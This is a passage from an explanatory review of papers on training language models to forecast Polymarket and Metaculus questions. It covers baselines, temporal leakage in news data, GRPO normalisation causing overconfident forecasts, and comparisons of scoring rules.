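| Politics (Le) | 30.7% | 0.213 |
| Sports (Le) | 35.3% | 0.228 |
| Crypto (Le) | 44.3% | 0.247 |

A score of 0.197 would show real skill on a test full of cryptocurrency questions, but if the test's share of yes answers were close to Polymarket's overall share, giving every question the same forecast would score at least as well. The researchers could have checked whether the model beat such a forecast by using the share of yes answers in their training set as the prediction for every test question.

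The other obvious comparison, which the paper doesn't make, is with Polymarket's price for each question. It would have shown how the models did against people betting money on the same events. Turtel and colleagues included market prices in their follow-up paper. Comparing scores across papers is no substitute, because the score depends so much on the questions. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179, but on a different set of questions, so that doesn't show it is the better forecaster.

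The paper could have included a third baseline, the average of several forecasts from the base model. The models generated their answers with some randomness, which adds to the Brier score. If a model's forecasts for the same question typically varied by 10 points (one standard deviation), averaging many of them would lower its score by nearly 0.01 without any training.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

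Any test on past events risks temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Turtel and colleagues write that they collected news "14 days prior to question resolution". This most naturally means that the articles stop two weeks before the question resolves, but it could also mean that they come from those two weeks, in which case some might report the result. Large-scale leakage seems unlikely, because a model that could regularly read the answers would score far better than 0.20.

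Even a little leakage could matter when the gains are so small. If the articles revealed the answer to one question in twenty, and a model would otherwise have had a Brier score of 0.30 on those questions, its average score would improve by 0.015. A model could also benefit from a partial hint. Zhang and Stadie show that moving a forecast halfway to the outcome reduces its Brier score by 75%, because halving the error divides its square by four.

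Even a firm cutoff date wouldn't guarantee articles free of later information. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines often get dates wrong. One search restricted to January through September 2024 returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. Search engines can also rank old pages using later information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

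Choosing questions because they have already resolved can also give away the answers to those that resolved well before their closing dates, as with the rocket launch. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early, as had at least 10% of the questions in another dataset. Turtel and colleagues selected questions by when they resolved and describe no filter for those scheduled to close later, though they added one in the follow-up.

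The comparison with the control reduces the concern about leakage but doesn't remove it. The base and control copies had the same articles and dates, so leakage would have helped them too, but it might have helped the trained copies more. If some training articles revealed the outcome, traces that relied on them would usually have ranked first, and the model would have learned to rely on such articles. The control copies were trained on random rankings, so they couldn't have learned this.

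A smaller concern is how the researchers decided when to stop training. They stopped once accuracy had levelled off, which is normally judged on a separate validation set. Turtel and colleagues don't describe one, and the training and test sets account for all the questions they collected. If they measured accuracy on the test questions, the final scores are inflated, though probably only slightly, since scores that have levelled off differ little from one pass to the next.

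One of the paper's sample test questions, "Will Modi win reelection?" (outcome: yes), is also hard to explain. India's election result came on June 4, 2024, more than six months before the test period began and even before the first training question resolved. Michigan Public (2024) reported that day that Narendra Modi's alliance was leading with 288 of the 543 seats. The question may have ended up in the wrong list, or Polymarket's records may give a misleading date. A single misplaced question could change the average score by no more than 0.0004 and doesn't prove that the test set was contaminated, but it is a reason to check the dates of the other 2,299 questions.

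## How was the paper received, and what came after it?

The paper drew little public discussion. A summary the researchers posted on an online forum got one comment. The commenter wanted to see how the models' reasoning had changed. They also doubted that Polymarket had enough questions to train a model to outperform human forecasters, and suggested having a language model write new ones. Lightning Rod Labs did this in its later papers.

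In a longer discussion elsewhere, one reader asked for the code, and another warned that a model trained this way might memorize results instead of learning to predict. A third thought the paper was only about making small models work better and was not relevant to the leading ones. That reading was fair, because the experiment used two 14-billion-parameter models, but the company has since improved the forecasts of a model more than eight times that size.

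Lightning Rod Labs doesn't list the February 2025 paper among its research results on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The later work came with materials that readers can use to check it. For their May 2025 follow-up, Turtel and colleagues released the test questions, the headlines, and the model's reasoning and forecasts. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) released the training data and the trained model.

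### What other researchers took from it

In an independent study, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The model then forecast better on questions from Metaculus. Chandak, Goel and colleagues call this improvement consistent with Turtel and colleagues' two 2025 papers. Their study isn't a replication, because it used reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward. They mistakenly say that *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* did the same.

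The improvement barely carried over to open-ended questions, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, where the model has to name an answer and say how confident it is. Chandak and colleagues score these answers on a scale where higher is better and an answer given with no confidence gets zero. Training on yes-or-no questions raised the score from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on the same number of open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. They argue that yes-or-no questions teach less because a model can reason badly and still be right half the time. Some of what a model learns from Polymarket may therefore be useful only for yes-or-no questions.

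*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* credits the two 2025 papers with improving Brier scores by 5–10% and recommends training on outcomes as a practical approach when there is enough data. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

Others object that the models never learn to look for information. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, point out that Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of news, so training couldn't improve its searching. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* makes the same criticism. It cites the May 2025 follow-up, both here and when describing work that builds on Halawi and colleagues' framework. But the criticism applies equally to the February paper, in which GPT-4o wrote the search queries and the models in training only read the results.

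Letting a model search for itself makes leakage harder to prevent. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* examined 200 runs in which a model searched freely for news about past events, and only 7% were free of later information. Blocking pages dated after a cutoff raised that share to 88.5%. In the remaining runs, the model still found later events described on pages with earlier dates. The leaks also harmed training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the restricted searches scored 0.200 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, against 0.256 for one trained on the unrestricted searches.

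Han and colleagues avoid the problem by using events that haven't happened yet. Each evening their system selects about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and the model searches the web and forecasts the answers. A day later the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model. Three models improved over successive rounds. This method limits training to very short-term questions, since waiting months for each outcome would make it extremely slow.

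### A stricter test in May 2025

Three months after the first paper, Turtel and colleagues published *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, which later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They trained DeepSeek-R1 14B again, but this time they used DPO only as a baseline and focused on forms of reinforcement learning. In these methods, the model writes several forecasts for a question, receives a reward based on each one's Brier score, and becomes more likely to produce the reasoning behind the better ones.

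The new test fixed several weaknesses of the old one. For each question, the researchers picked a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close, rather than counting back from its resolution, and collected headlines from before that date. All the forecast dates in the test fell after the last training question had resolved. The researchers kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, to avoid favoring those that resolved early. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to flag questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date, and dropped those questions. They compared the forecasters on the remaining 1,265 questions using paired tests.

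| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

GRPO and ReMax are reinforcement learning methods. Both trained models in the table learned from 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 more that a language model wrote from sources such as news articles. When the researchers used only the Polymarket questions, ReMax had the best Brier score (0.199) and the best calibration error (0.067) of the methods they tried, which included DPO.

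The market beat every model by a wide margin. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The ReMax model's lead over o1, a much larger model, was statistically significant, but part of that lead came from combining seven forecasts. The modified GRPO model's lead of 0.010 over o1 was not significant.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every question, adding a cent to each price for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money if its forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0 or 100 cents, its bets against the market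 did no better than chance. These were hypothetical trades at the last quoted price, so they don't show that someone could have bought enough shares at those prices to earn much.

### Why dividing by the spread made forecasts extreme

The follow-up also provides evidence about the weakness in the February ranking. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several forecasts for the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

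A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the forecast's reward (minus its Brier score), μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With two forecasts, the better reward is above the average by half the difference between the two rewards, and the worse one is below it by the same amount. The standard deviation is also half the difference, so dividing by it always gives +1 and −1, whether the forecasts were one point apart or ninety. As with the DPO ranking, training then uses only which forecast was better, not how much better.

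For an event with a 70% chance of happening, the effect on a forecast of 95% competing with one of 70% is:

| Outcome | How often | Advantage of the 95% forecast without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | +0.044 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.206 | −1 |
| Average | – | −0.031 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training discourages the 95% forecast. With the division, training encourages it.

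Turtel and colleagues used four forecasts per question, which preserves some information about the relative sizes of the errors within a group but doesn't solve the problem. If three forecasts are 70% and one is 95%, the 95% forecast gets an advantage of +1.73 when the event happens and −1.73 when it doesn't, although its error is far larger when the event doesn't happen.

The researchers give essentially this explanation for the overconfidence they saw. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a forecast of 0.000 for whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, and its written reasoning described the chance as "almost zero". The share of forecasts in the top or bottom tenth fell to 7.9% when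 the division was removed.

An extreme forecast can be justified, so these shares alone don't measure overconfidence. Because they come from GRPO models, they are also only indirect evidence about the DPO models. Still, they show that discarding the size of forecasting errors can have a large effect, and that the researchers recognized the problem within months.

Removing the division created a different problem, with some answers switching between Chinese and English or breaking down into fragments. For the larger training run, the researchers added penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations. The penalties made both problems less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

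Other developers have adopted parts of this approach. Chandak and colleagues cite the May paper when they leave out the division, and Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, refers readers to it for the basic setup. Neither follows the paper's advice to show the model each question only once. Thinking Machines uses two passes and gets most of the improvement in the first, while Chandak and colleagues use five. The mostly open-ended questions that Chandak and colleagues use may be harder to overfit, but repeated passes clearly don't always ruin a forecasting model.

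### Training on questions written from the news

In *Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, Turtel and colleagues used only generated training questions. They generated the questions from news published before a cutoff date and asked about what would happen next. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used later news to determine the outcomes. People didn't have to write or settle the training questions, but mistakes by Gemini could put wrong answers into the data.

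They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of these questions, using the logarithmic score as the reward without dividing by the spread. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large, had a Brier score of 0.211. On 500 new generated questions, the trained model's Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198.

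Better calibration probably accounts for about half of the improvement on Metaculus. The calibration term in the Brier score is roughly the square of the expected calibration error. By that estimate, it fell from 0.047 to 0.011, a drop of 0.036, while the Brier score as a whole improved by 0.068. The rest would have to come mainly from telling likely and unlikely events apart.

The researchers also tested whether combining forecasts could improve accuracy as much as training did. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Metaculus score only slightly, to 0.239, and made its score on the generated questions slightly worse. Random variation between forecasts therefore explains little of the gain from training.

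The separation between training and testing was looser than in May 2025. The training forecasts ran until January 30, 2025, and the test forecasts began on February 1. But the questions covered events up to several weeks ahead, so some training outcomes may date from February or later. The model might therefore have learned about events that a forecaster on February 1 couldn't have known. This could have helped on some test questions, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

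### Comparing five scoring rules

In August 2026 the company's researchers published *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* with Ville Satopää of the business school INSEAD and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, whose research made superforecasters well known. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with five different strictly proper scores as rewards, using the same data and training settings each time. Of these scores, Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives extra weight to errors near 50%.

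Under the February ranking, all five scores would have put every pair of forecasts in the same order and so produced the same training data. Used directly as rewards, they produced somewhat different models:

| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
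| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so making them all more extreme or lowering them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The increase from 0.725 to 0.751 suggests that training with the Brier reward made the model somewhat better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, as well as better calibrated.

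The 965 test questions also allow the base-rate check that was missing before. Since 28.5% of them resolved yes, forecasting 28.5% every time would score 0.204. Even the original model beat this, and the trained models did much better.

The differences between the rewards are less certain than the improvement over the original model. In the main comparison, the researchers trained only one model with each reward, and the Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one by just 0.0005. Beta(8,8) stands out more clearly because it hardly improved calibration. This may be partly because its reward changes little between forecasts of 90% and 99%.

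### How AI forecasters compare now

Comparing scores across these papers doesn't measure progress, because each paper used different questions. The same *Future-as-Label* model, for example, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions and 0.198 on generated ones.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o scored 0.133 on ForecastBench in 2024 and superforecasters scored 0.096, where lower is better. The February paper's models roughly matched GPT-4o, so they were still well short of the best human forecasters. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark. Lightning Rod Labs says that its 32-billion-parameter model, Foresight-32B, consistently ranks near the top of ForecastBench. The finding that Polymarket clearly outperformed o1 and the trained 14-billion-parameter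 models dates from 2025, before much of this progress, so it is a poor guide to how today's best systems would do against the market.
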